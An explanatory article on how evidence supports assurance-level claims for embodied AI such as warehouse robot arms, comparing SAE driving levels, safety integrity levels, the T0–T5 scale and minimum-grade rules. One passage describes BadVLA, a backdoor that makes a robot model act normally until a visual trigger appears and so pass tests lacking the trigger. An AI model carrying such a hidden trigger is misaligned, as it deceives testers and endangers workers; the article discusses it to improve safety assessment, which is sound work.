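# Assurance levels for embodied AI: what evidence can support a claimed level

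## What an assurance level measures

An assurance level is a grade for how strongly evidence supports a stated claim about a system. Suppose a logistics company claims that a robot arm in its Leeds warehouse can pick goods safely beside people. The grade applies to that claim rather than to the arm itself, because the same arm could earn a high grade for picking cartons in Leeds and a low one for handling medicines in a hospital where nobody has tried it.

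The Leeds arm is embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical machine. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an engineering conference panel, lists self-driving cars, warehouse robots, inspection drones and assistive robots in healthcare among the common examples. The panel wanted people to treat embodied AI as a complete system, because a highly capable algorithm does not guarantee a safe product. The arm might run a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Whether the arm hurts anyone also depends on the gripper, the camera positions, the speed limit near people, the emergency stop and the person watching. The deployed configuration is the exact combination of model version, software, hardware, tools, settings, safeguards and supervision in use at a site. A new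 gripper or a model update creates a new deployed configuration, even if the arm looks the same.

The claim also needs a stated operating domain, which is the set of places, tasks, people, speeds and conditions it covers. For example, the domain might be cartons of up to five kilograms, in two aisles, with trained staff, on a dry floor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also proposes a T0–T5 scale of trustworthiness, rejects labels as broad as "indoor operation" because they leave out things that change the risk, such as payload, type of object and distance from people. Even a well-defined domain does not specify the operating profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs. Two warehouses may both let people come within reach of the arm, but this may happen twice a week in one and every few minutes in the other.

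The company sets out its reasons in a structured argument called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim concerns safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes an argument in which sub-claims support a top-level claim, evidence supports the sub-claims, and each step of reasoning holds only under stated assumptions. In Leeds, the top-level claim might rest on the sub-claim that the arm slows down whenever a worker comes within reach, which tests of the worker-detection sensor might support. Adler and Klaes use the example of an infrared camera, which detects workers only if their body heat shows through their clothing. If staff wear insulated jackets in winter, that assumption may fail, and the claims that depend on it lose their support.

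Adler and Klaes also point out that what a claim covers depends on who makes it. A component supplier vouches for properties of the component, a manufacturer for safety in the intended use, and an operator for safety in the specific use. The Leeds claim is an operator's claim, so a manufacturer's file alone cannot support it.

The claimed level is the assurance level that a maker or operator says its system has reached. The supported level is the highest level that the available evidence justifies. A company can raise the claimed level by issuing a statement, without the evidence needed to raise the supported level. Engineers and regulators disagree about which evidence is sufficient.

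### Capability, autonomy and assurance

An assurance level measures how well the evidence supports a claim about a system. People often confuse assurance scales with capability and autonomy scales. A capability scale grades what a system can do. For example, the robot maker AgiBot's scale runs from G1, basic automation, through reusable and learned skills, to G5, an end-to-end embodied model. An autonomy scale grades systems by how much they do without a person and who steps in when they fail.

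These grades can vary independently. Yang and colleagues note that a robot with a very general model may deserve only a low assurance grade if its monitoring, fallback or evidence is weak, while a narrow industrial machine may deserve a high one within a tightly limited and extensively tested domain. The Leeds arm could handle ten thousand products and work all night without a supervisor even if nobody had measured how hard it hits a forearm.

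Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that PlusAI aimed to commercially deploy factory-built Level 4 trucks in 2027, and that the company's "Safety Case Readiness" had risen to 93.4% in the first half of 2026. Level 4 describes how much of the driving the truck is meant to do. Safety Case Readiness is the company's own indicator of progress on its safety case, and it rose while the autonomy level stayed the same.

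A high autonomy level increases the evidence a company needs to support a safety claim, but is not itself part of that evidence. The claim is harder to support when no person remains to catch a mistake. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) advises that a higher automation level raises the threshold for validation, documentation and monitoring after deployment, and that a less automated machine with a narrower job may be more practical.

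### The SAE driving levels

The best-known autonomy scale is the set of six driving levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The standard, which engineers usually call J3016, sorts driving features mainly by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback. The driving task is steering, controlling speed and watching the road. The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for.

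| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Unrestricted |
| 1, driver assistance | System steers or controls speed; driver does the rest | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | A user who must respond when the system asks | Limited |
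| 4, high | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | Unrestricted |

SAE International calls the conditions for which a feature is designed its operational design domain. "Operating domain" extends the same idea beyond roads.

SAE International states in J3016 that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a level to express what it designed the feature to do. According to the standard, no complete set of tests exists that could conclusively verify a feature's level. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, a report by the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, describes a method for sorting features into levels that has the same limit. It notes that an assessor needs the manufacturer's own description of a feature's proper use to sort the feature correctly.

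A driving feature's level follows the role that the design gives to each party, so poor performance by the car or the user does not by itself change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot drive. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to intervene, even though its developers are still finding out how well it works. The user of a Level 3 feature who falls asleep at the wheel still has the role of taking over.

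SAE International also says that its J3016 driving automation levels do not measure safety or performance, so a feature that does not meet the definition of Level 4 is not necessarily unsafe. A higher level does not mean a better system. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder technical task.

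A manufacturer typically draws on its design work and testing when it assigns a level, but J3016 imposes no requirements, so the manufacturer need not show that work to anyone. Two companies could both assign Level 4, one after years of road tests and the other while still designing its system, and a buyer could not tell them apart by the label. Specialists can also get the definitions wrong. Exponent describes Level 3 as requiring human monitoring at all times, but under J3016 the Level 3 user need not supervise the system and must only be ready to respond.

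### Older schemes that tie a level to evidence

Other branches of engineering have long used levels that a maker must earn. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, in IEC 61508, its general standard for safety-related electronics and software. A SIL applies to a safety function, such as "stop the arm when a person crosses the light barrier". It is not a property of a component, a point that the equipment maker spells out in Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*

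A SIL begins as a requirement. Engineers estimate the risk that would follow if the function failed and find the corresponding SIL. They then choose safety measures from tables that list what each SIL requires at each step of development, as Adler and Klaes explain. In *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university lecture slides, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the required, claimed and achieved SIL, which is close to the distinction between a claimed and a supported level. They list three things that achieving a SIL requires together, which are quantified evidence that the function meets its reliability target, an architecture that tolerates enough faults, and protection against systematic failures, such as those caused by errors in design or software.

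The reliability targets use two scales. For a function that acts rarely, as Omron explains in a second note, the target is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Adler and Klaes give the SIL 4 target on the first scale as between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. The relevant standard for machinery such as the Leeds arm is IEC 62061. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, gives the SIL 2 target in its guide *IEC 62061* as between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At the higher rate, a stop function running day and night would fail dangerously about once in 114 years.

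The 2005 edition of IEC 62061 also gave each subsystem, such as a sensor or a controller, a "claim limit", the highest SIL that any safety function using the subsystem could claim. A table corrected in IEC (2008) bases this limit on the subsystem's design. If 60% to 90% of a subsystem's failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics, the limit is SIL 1 when a single fault can disable it, SIL 2 when it can survive one fault, and SIL 3 when it can survive more than one. IEC replaced the term with "maximum SIL" in the 2021 edition.

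Omron warns that a good subsystem does not by itself make a good safety function, since the claim limit is only the highest SIL that could be claimed for a function using that subsystem. According to Omron, the maker can establish a claim limit by meeting either the design requirements for that SIL or "proven in use" requirements, which rest on the subsystem's operating history. These standards thus already allow a record from elsewhere to count as evidence, under conditions.

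Learned models fit the scheme badly. Adler and Klaes observe that the failure-rate targets apply only to random hardware faults. The standards class every software fault as systematic and do not explicitly specify how effective the listed software measures must be, so nobody can show that a new measure for a neural network is as good as an old measure for ordinary code. In 2022 Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, which left the best of them short of the SIL 4 band by a factor of ten. The comparison is somewhat harsh because many misclassifications endanger no one, but a designer who wants to use that argument has to make it for the particular machine. Adler and Klaes recommend assurance cases for this reason. Rueß (2022) argued more broadly, in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, that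 safety engineers knew how to certify deterministic systems in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator as the last resort, but that embodied systems that learn are not deterministic and do not operate in such settings.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products, comes closer to a pure assurance scale. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 evaluators test the product's functions against its specification. By EAL4 they also examine the design and part of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formally verified design. A higher level means a more thorough evaluation, so a product with few security features can reach a higher level than one with many. The result covers a stated version and configuration of the product, under stated assumptions about its surroundings.

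### Four kinds of evidence and two versions of the rule

Evidence for the Leeds claim can come from four places, and each gives a view of something different.

- A declaration is a statement by the maker or operator that a property holds, offered without evidence that others can check; an outsider who reads it observes only that the company is willing to make it.
- A simulation result records how a model of the arm behaves in a model of the warehouse.
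- A record from another deployment captures how a similar robot behaved at another site, or how the same robot behaved with different software.
- Evidence from the deployed system records how the Leeds arm itself behaves, in its deployed configuration, during tests on the spot and in daily work.

Under one demanding rule, a claim to a higher assurance level needs evidence from the system as deployed. Declarations, simulation results and records from other deployments do not count as such evidence. The rule has a strict and a moderate version.

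Under the strict version, the three weaker kinds of evidence do not count. Suppose the supplier has simulated a million picks, and an identical arm has worked in Rotterdam for two years without injuring anyone. Neither fact raises the level that can be claimed for the Leeds arm on opening day. Only tests on the installed arm, and later its working record, can do that.

Under the moderate version, the weaker kinds of evidence count only when supported by transfer evidence, meaning evidence that a result from one setting also holds in the deployed system. The company might repeat several hundred of the simulated picks on the real arm and compare the measured stopping distances and contact forces with the predicted ones. If they agree, the simulation counts as evidence for the situations that the comparison covers. To use the Rotterdam record, the company would have to show that the configuration,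 operating domain and operating profile match those in Leeds, or that the differences do not affect safety. A declaration gains least from this version because it contains no result to transfer, and if someone checks what it asserts, the evidence comes from the check.

Both versions leave the level unchanged if nobody has tested a link, but they differ in how much a successful test counts. The strict version is simple to apply, and assessors don't have to argue over whether two warehouses are alike. However, it discards information about rare hazards that nobody should stage with real people, such as a worker falling into the path of the arm. The moderate version keeps that information but requires trusting whoever designs and judges the comparison.

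Yang and colleagues offer some support for both the strict and the moderate version. They hold that claims about a deployment require evidence from the configured system, because changing a sensor, tool, payload or controller changes both what the robot can do and the risk it poses. In their table of evaluation stages, simulation covers physical interaction only in part and field exposure not at all, and a pilot deployment is the only stage that covers field exposure. But a pilot only partly covers the system's requirements and the model's behaviour, which other stages cover better. They conclude that no single type of evidence is sufficient, which is closer to the moderate version than to the strict one.

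## Rules that limit a level by its weakest evidence

A claim that the Leeds arm works safely beside people holds only if the sensor detects the worker, the stop signal arrives in time, the gripper presses no harder than the tests predicted, and the supervisor notices when something goes wrong. Some of these conditions will have better evidence than others, so an assessor who wants to state a single assurance level needs a way to combine the evidence. Under the weakest-link rule, the assessor rates the claim no higher than its least well-supported condition.

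### The T0–T5 scale

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang and colleagues, July 2026) includes a version of this rule in its T0–T5 scale. The scale grades how strongly evidence supports the claim that an embodied system does its tasks reliably while risk stays within acceptable bounds. Each level applies to a particular claim rather than to the robot.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Who deals with failures |
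|---|---|---|
| T0, none | Nothing yet, although the robot may have performed well in demonstrations | Often unreported |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and workspace | People, who supervise continuously |
| T2, partial | Selected skills, with monitoring and explicit limits on what the robot may do | The system stops after a known fault, but a person must be ready to step in |
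| T3, conditional | A complete task, from perception to recovery, under validated conditions | The system recovers from specified problems or asks for help while there is still time |
| T4, high | Several tasks within a validated operating domain | The system handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5, sustained | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and configurations change | As at T4, with a review process that can restrict or withdraw what the robot may do |

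Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. T0 covers prototypes whose makers have shown successes without reporting how often the robot failed or how much a person helped by remote control. The example for T1 is a guarded industrial sequence in a restricted workspace. The example for T3 is a warehouse robot that does specified pick-and-place jobs with validated payloads and object types, and its level does not carry over to new tools or untested objects. At T4, the robot's local protection must keep working even if the robot loses its planner, learned model or network connection. T5 means that the operator has a working process for deciding, after each change, whether the existing evidence still justifies what the robot does, not that the robot is safe everywhere.

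An assessor judges the level on five dimensions, which Yang and colleagues describe as jointly necessary:

- Capability adequacy is how well the robot does the job across the conditions it will meet.
- Safety and residual risk covers how often and how badly the robot breaks safety limits, including on runs where it completes the task.
- System assurance covers the sensing, computing, control and hardware protection that let the robot act dependably and fall back when something fails.
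- Evidence sufficiency is how well the formal, statistical, experimental and operational evidence covers this system, task and operating domain.
- Deployment governance is the monitoring, intervention, incident response and change control that keep the claim valid during use.

An assurance level can be no higher than the level supported for the safety-critical dimension with the weakest evidence. The Leeds company could not make up for an untested emergency stop with a faster picking rate. It also could not make up for poor picking with very strict safeguards, because safeguards that keep the robot from ever moving also keep it from doing its job.

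Yang and colleagues say a system can also move down the scale if its evidence has expired, monitoring has become unavailable, incidents remain unresolved, or its configuration or operating domain has changed. A new gripper could therefore lower the Leeds arm's level even if the arm had worked without incident. To move the arm up, the company has to match any added capability or responsibility with stronger safeguards, evidence and governance.

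Yang and colleagues say the scale is analytical and is not a certification scheme. They leave numerical thresholds, acceptable residual risk and required evidence to standards for each domain. A standard for warehouse arms, for instance, would have to state which safeguards are mandatory, which scenarios the maker must test, and when an assessor must re-examine the arm.

This makes the cap somewhat hard for an assessor to apply. The paper describes each level as a whole and gives no separate scale for each of the five dimensions, so an assessor has no set of grades from which to take the lowest. It also does not say which dimensions are safety-critical. In addition, the levels mix strength of evidence with independence from people. A thoroughly tested arm that needs continuous supervision fits the description of T1, while a less thoroughly tested arm that works without supervision might seem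 to belong higher. The requirement for matching evidence should prevent the second arm from being rated higher, but only once somebody has set the thresholds.

### A minimum over the necessary evidence

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a more explicit rule. It defines an AI sandbox as any controlled and instrumented environment for testing an AI system at bounded risk, such as a simulator, a laboratory rig or a supervised trial. It lists fifteen dimensions on which the evidence from a sandbox can be strong or weak. These include how well the test reproduces sensor readings, timing and physical contact, whether the testers injected faults and attacks, and whether anyone has compared the results with the real setting.

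An assessor grades each dimension against a stated claim. Strong means documented measurements and reviewable records support the dimension. Moderate means the support is documented and plausible, but validation, calibration, replication or the records are incomplete. Weak means the evidence is partial or indirect, or misses the conditions that matter most in deployment. Absent means the necessary evidence does not exist. The grades are ordered Absent < Weak < Moderate < Strong, with no numerical distances between them.

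For a claim D, the assessor then picks out Rel(D), the set of dimensions whose failure would each be enough to invalidate the argument for D. Writing e(d) for the grade of dimension d, the highest level that the evidence licenses is

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

The formula follows from what "necessary" means. The claim fails if any dimension d in Rel(D) fails, so an assessor cannot be more assured of the claim than of d, and the claim's grade g can be no higher than e(d). Because this holds for every d in Rel(D), the highest possible g is the lowest of the grades e(d).

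Under this rule, improving a dimension other than the lowest does not raise the level. If the evidence for stopping time in Leeds is Weak and the evidence for camera realism is Moderate, raising the camera evidence to Strong leaves the claim at Weak. If two dimensions tie for lowest, the company has to improve both before the level rises. The company can use the rule to choose which test to run next.

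A fifth label, Unclear, applies when an assessor cannot decide from the available evidence. Singh and colleagues keep the label in the full profile, because an assessor should not guess a grade, but they count it as Absent when they calculate what a claim can be licensed for. Unavailable evidence is no more useful to someone relying on the claim than evidence that does not exist. Also, if Unclear counted as Moderate, a company could improve its level by withholding a Weak result.

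Singh and colleagues treat each step from one setting to another as a further necessary dimension. A long and repeatable record in simulation therefore cannot raise a claim about the warehouse above the grade for transfer from simulation to the warehouse. This is slightly more generous than the moderate version of the rule on deployed evidence. In an example about a self-driving system tested in a simulator, Singh and colleagues grade transfer as Weak even though nobody has compared the results with the road, whereas the moderate version would give no credit.

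### A robot that succeeds in simulation

Singh and colleagues apply the formula to four hypothetical test campaigns built around real tools. One concerns a robot arm that runs a vision-language-action model. The model completes a large share of its tasks in a simulator, and its developer concludes that the robot can safely work with people in a shared workspace.

The developer ran a simulated test campaign that varies the scenes in a controlled way and saves the full state of each run. The developer also used SIMPLER, a published method that compares how several control policies rank on matched simulated and real tasks. If policy A beats policy B in both settings, the simulator has preserved at least their relative order.

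| Dimension | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Strong | The simulator records the state of each run |
| Controllability | Strong | The testers can vary scenes and interventions |
| Scalability | Strong | Many runs can take place in parallel |
| Transfer to real tasks | Moderate | Policies were compared on matched real tasks, under ordinary conditions |
| Contact and actuator realism | Weak | Nobody has validated the contact forces |
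| Timing | Weak | Nobody has measured the delay from camera to movement under realistic computing load |
| Attacks and faults | Weak | The tests omit hidden triggers and false depth readings |

The claim about shared workspaces depends on the last four dimensions, and the lowest grade among them is Weak, so L(D) is Weak. More simulated runs would not raise it, since they would improve scalability, which is already Strong. The robot could finish a million simulated tasks and still press too hard on a person's wrist, because it can succeed in those tasks without getting that force right.

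Omitting hidden triggers matters for a similar reason. Singh and colleagues cite BadVLA, a training attack that makes a model behave normally until a particular object or visual pattern appears, and then move differently. The attack worked in simulated manipulation. The compromised model would have a high success rate on a test suite that never includes the trigger.

The remaining claim compares the policies on ordinary tasks, within the conditions of the matched tests. It can help a developer choose between two models, but it does not cover people. To restore the original claim, the developer would have to improve the evidence on contact, timing and fault coverage together. Even if all three reached Strong, the claim would rise only to Moderate, because transfer would then have the lowest grade.

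### An attack detector moved to another water plant

The other example uses SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers and process instruments. Researchers use it to study attacks on industrial control systems. Suppose a detector recognises attacks on SWaT, and its maker claims it will protect a particular water plant.

In this example, observability is Strong because the process data are recorded. Containment is Strong because the testers can attack the equipment without endangering a public supply, and network realism is Strong because the controllers communicate as they would in a working plant. A buyer might expect a high assurance level because of these three grades and the use of real hardware.

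But the claim is about the target plant, where the layout may differ and an attacker may have access to different parts of the network. Singh and colleagues therefore grade the attack evidence as Weak. The testbed is well equipped for running attacks, but nobody has shown that these attacks represent the ones the target plant would face. Transfer between the plants is also Weak, so the minimum grade is Weak. To illustrate how much can change within one industry, they point to WADI, a second water testbed with a different process and a different set of attacks.

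The remaining claim is that the detector behaved as recorded on the tested plant against the recorded attacks. It still needs evidence that the process measurements and attack labels were correct, but it no longer needs evidence about other plants because it does not cover them.

Attack recordings that give Weak support to a claim about protecting the target plant may give Strong support to a claim about SWaT. A company can therefore raise its supported level by gathering better evidence or by narrowing its claim. Both are legitimate, but a buyer who compares products by grade alone could prefer one whose Strong claim is too narrow to be useful.

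### Safeguards that change the claim

A company can also change the machine so that safety no longer depends on the weakly supported part. Suppose the Leeds company fits the arm with a separate hardware device that cuts power to the motors when the contact force passes a limit. The company can then claim that the arm will not exceed the force limit, whatever commands the model outputs, instead of claiming that the learned model moves safely beside people.

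The necessary dimensions depend on the claim. For a guarded claim, Singh and colleagues centre the assessment on whether the limit is valid and whether the device can observe what it needs to, act in time, and stop the arm. The quality of the model's own perception may not be a necessary dimension. If so, a Weak grade for camera realism would no longer limit the claim's level, even though the camera evidence had not improved.

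This works only if the safeguard is independent. If the cut-off relies on the same camera as the model, an error that fools the model may also disable the cut-off. A stop command also isn't independent if it waits in the same blocked software queue as the movement commands. Installing the safeguard is not enough to justify a grade. For an emergency stop, Singh and colleagues want a record of the event that triggered it, the measured delay of the relay, and the final state of the motors under load. These are tests of the installed equipment, so the company still has to test in Leeds, though the safeguard changes what it has to test.

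In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for surrounding a learned model with simpler components, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. They argue that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, and that engineers do not understand the inside of a learned model well enough to supply the missing evidence. The surrounding components can give strong assurance for the whole system with only weak assumptions about the AI.

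Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that a guard can have the same kind of weakness as the system it guards. A force limiter only has to measure force, but the guard on a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which usually requires learned perception. They suggest layering different types of guard, with simpler guards monitoring more complex ones, but they still list assurance for AI-based perception as an open research problem.

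The safe response may also be hard to define. Yang and colleagues note that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. A bolted-down arm can usually cut its power without falling over, but a humanoid carrying a box cannot. The guarded claim is also narrower than the original one, since a force limiter, for example, does not prevent the arm from dropping a carton on someone's foot.

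### Gates in place of grades

Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes a readiness score that only some dimensions can limit. The paper divides the evidence about a robot into four layers, from task competence to safety and governance. Five dimensions act as gates: safety, security, governance, readiness for updates, and the robot's awareness of the boundaries of its site. If the evidence for any gate falls below its minimum threshold, the overall score is capped or blocked, however well the robot does its tasks. The remaining dimensions are weighted, so strength in one can offset weakness in another.

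The choice of gates follows a principle much like the one behind Rel(D). A dimension becomes a gate if its failure can invalidate the deployment regardless of competence, for example by causing unacceptable physical harm, letting the robot operate outside its intended boundary, or leaving nobody accountable. High maintenance costs do not qualify because they make a deployment less worthwhile but usually not illegitimate.

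Under Ando's scheme, two robots that both pass the safety gate can still score differently because one is cheaper to run. Under the minimum rule, running cost does not affect a safety claim. The gated score suits a manager deciding whether to deploy a robot, and the minimum suits an assessor deciding how far to believe a particular claim. The gates also depend heavily on their thresholds, since a small difference in evidence near a threshold can decide whether a robot passes. Ando leaves the thresholds to each domain, as Yang and colleagues do.

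Ando also asks researchers to list the dimensions they did not measure, and says that an unmeasured dimension is not a failed one. This is compatible with counting Unclear as Absent. If a researcher never tested a robot's security, the missing test does not show that the robot is insecure, but a buyer still has no basis for a claim that it is secure.

### What a minimum discards

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA wrote a standard for judging the credibility of simulations. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the version issued in July 2008, which scored a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, such as agreement with real data, quality of inputs and staff qualifications. Early drafts combined the eight scores by a weighted average. During the final review, NASA's Engineering Management Board reasoned that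 a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and replaced the average with the lowest of the eight scores.

Even then, the minimum was secondary to the eight separate scores. NASA's 2016 revision requires teams to assess and report credibility factor by factor, and its reporting requirements do not include an overall score. A decision-maker who sees only a minimum score of 1 cannot tell whether one factor is poor or all eight are. Singh and colleagues accept this point. They keep the full profile of grades and use the minimum only to limit what a reader may conclude from the profile.

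In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) used a mathematical model of audits, rather than robots, to measure how much information is lost by keeping only the lowest grade. They grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to falsify the records. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The model calculates the probability that an audit finds and reports a fault by multiplying the chance that the auditor catches the fault by the chance that the auditor reports it. If the records would not show the fault, the probability is zero.

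Three axes with four grades each give 64 possible audits. For each audit, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the detection rate for the type of fault it handles worst, and compared that rate with the scores from several ways of combining the grades.

| Way of combining grades | Audits credited with too much | Audits credited with too little |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
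| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks only if every grade is 3, otherwise zero | 0% | 35.9% |

The mean does badly because it lets a good grade on one axis hide a zero on another. The product overstates less often than the minimum, and all three rules were almost equally good at ranking the audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that averaging is wrong and that the minimum is one of several defensible rules. They keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis is weakest.

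Taking the minimum grade lost considerable information. Audits with an overall grade of 1 had worst-case detection rates anywhere from 0% to 51.6%. An audit graded 1, 3 and 3 had a rate of 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for one graded 2, 2 and 2, although the minimum ranks the first audit lower. These figures depend on probabilities that were assumed, not measured. Changing one assumption about audits in which a system reviews itself made the mean better than the minimum at ordering the audits.

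The reversal between those two audits points to a deeper problem with taking a minimum across dimensions, which assumes that a grade means the same on each. If Weak timing evidence leaves a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous delay and Weak camera evidence leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a missed worker, the rule still treats them as equal. Splitting one grade into two on a single dimension could also change the overall result without any change in the robot. The definitions used by Singh and colleagues reduce this problem by describing the state of the evidence in the same words for every dimension, but similar evidence can still leave very different risks.

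### Choosing the necessary dimensions

The result also depends on which dimensions the assessor includes in Rel(D). Adding a dimension can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. A careful assessor who thinks of an extra way the arm could hurt somebody may therefore report a lower level than a careless one, for the same arm and the same evidence. In the robot example, leaving out attacks, timing and contact would raise the claim from Weak to Moderate without any new tests.

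Singh and colleagues require the list of dimensions to come from an analysis of the hazards and threats behind the claim, within the limits of any applicable standards. The assessor must give a reason for each choice and may not drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. They admit that the assessor must still use judgement where no standard settles the choice. They also note that someone who forges evidence gains nothing by inflating one high grade, and would have to raise every dimension at the minimum. Quietly narrowing the list may be easier, so they want a separate review of the claim's scope.

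Assigning the grades also requires judgement. Singh and colleagues graded their own examples. They graded transfer as Weak in the driving case, where no comparison with the road existed, but another assessor could reasonably have chosen Absent. Babula and colleagues similarly reported that justifying the scores meant dealing with "shades of gray" when they applied NASA's scale to a structural model of the James Webb Space Telescope.

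The formula covers only items that are all necessary. Suppose the Leeds arm has two sensors, either of which can stop it on its own. Neither sensor is necessary, so neither belongs in Rel(D). The assessor has to enter the pair as one item, "at least one sensor detects the worker", and grade it by some other method that accounts for the chance that the same dust blinds both.

### Combining evidence as probabilities

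Even if every part of a claim has a strong grade, the whole claim may be false. Singh and colleagues state that their rule gives no probability of safety and no lower bound on reliability. Parts that work separately can fail when combined, as when an accurate model of the arm runs on the wrong clock. Small doubts can also add up. Suppose a claim needs ten things to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. The lowest individual chance is 95%, but the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if they are independent. In the worst case, where no two are ever false at the same time, it is 50%.

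A claim's probability can be no higher than the minimum probability among its items of evidence. It equals this minimum only if the doubts overlap completely, so that whenever the best supported item fails, the weaker ones fail too. *Position* (2026), a paper on how scores from AI evaluations should count as evidence, follows a common description in presenting the minimum as the conservative end of a family of rules rather than the uniquely correct one. The minimum is conservative compared with an average, but a product is more conservative.

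Another reason the paper gives for preferring the minimum to a product is that counting the same evidence twice lowers the product but not the minimum. This matters when dimensions overlap, for example when the same slow controller affects both timing and contact.

Other engineers calculate the combined probability directly. In the simplest method, from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an assessor estimates the probability that each basic claim is true given its evidence, then multiplies these probabilities to get the confidence in the top-level claim. For example, three claims at 99%, 99% and 60% give about 59%. *Assurance 2.0* calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon because one low probability pulls down the whole product. The multiplication assumes that the claims are independent. If they are not, the assessor needs a fuller model, such as a Bayesian network, which represents how each claim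 depends on the others.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the wider family of numerical methods, which all put numbers on parts of an argument and pass them up to the top-level claim. Some use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false. Researchers using Dempster–Shafer theory found that repeated multiplication could inflate or shrink the confidence as it moved up the argument. More recent methods, such as the one in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), are meant to revise the numbers while a system is running, whereas a grade from a one-off assessment stays fixed.

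Numerical methods can represent things that a minimum cannot, including backup sensors, partial doubts and the accumulation of many small risks, but the quality of their numbers is a weakness. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals and concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Diemert and Weber note in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) that the extra effort involved has also kept practitioners from adopting these methods. They built a model to estimate how that effort grows with the size of the argument.

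Singh and colleagues reply that a number would imply more precision than the evidence usually supports. This is persuasive for the Leeds arm before it opens, when nobody can say whether the chance of a timing fault is 2% or 10%. It is weaker for a safety relay with a long, well-documented failure history, because using only the grade would ignore good data. An assessor can also combine the two approaches by refusing a high level while any necessary item is Weak, then calculating a probability for the items that have reliable numbers.

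Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, rejects the common scale that both approaches need. Tan studied AI in engineering design and argues that a deterministic check, a statistical guarantee and an expert's judgement are different kinds of assurance with no overall order. In a trial analysis of an aircraft wing spar, some of the calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer. The procedure referred those results to an engineer instead of passing them or giving them a middling grade. Readers can see what kind of support each part has, but they get no single level for comparing two products.

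### Whether capped levels predict fewer failures

A level is most useful to a buyer if robots with higher levels cause less harm. None of these proposals includes a field study that tests this for a capped level. The model by Ghanem and Al-Bander comes closest to such a test. In it, the audit with the higher grade had better worst-case detection in 70.5% of comparisons, the same in 24.2%, and worse in 5.4%. Most of the ties were between audits that scored zero. But Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated both the grades and the outcomes from their own assumptions, so the results show that the rule is reasonably consistent with the model but don't show how it would perform in practice.

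Ando acknowledges that the readiness score has no large-scale predictive validation and describes how researchers could obtain it. They would record each robot's profile at the start of a pilot, then measure how often people had to intervene, adjusted for operating time, and how long the robot ran before a serious failure or withdrawal. If robots with better scores did not need fewer interventions or fail less often, the dimensions, their weights or the recording method would have to change.

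In such a study, researchers would have to compare robots doing similar jobs with similar operating profiles. Operators are likely to give highly rated robots harder work with less supervision, so those robots could have more incidents per hour even if the ratings were sound. Researchers would also need many sites, because serious injuries are rare enough that a few warehouses might record none at any level.

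## Declarations by the maker or operator

An assessor can only rate a claim that somebody has made, and the claim usually comes in a declaration. The Leeds company could issue one on the day the arm is delivered, before anyone has switched it on. It could write "this robot works safely beside people" just as easily if the arm were dangerous. Declarations therefore add very little support to a safety claim, although an assessor still needs them for other purposes.

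### What a declaration establishes

A declaration settles what the arm is for. The Leeds site stocks no glass bottles, so an inspector could watch the arm there for a month without learning whether the maker designed it to handle them as well as cartons. The SAE driving levels depend on the manufacturer's account for the same reason. The declaration also sets the scope of the claim, names a company that a regulator can fine or an injured worker can sue, and gives others something to test.

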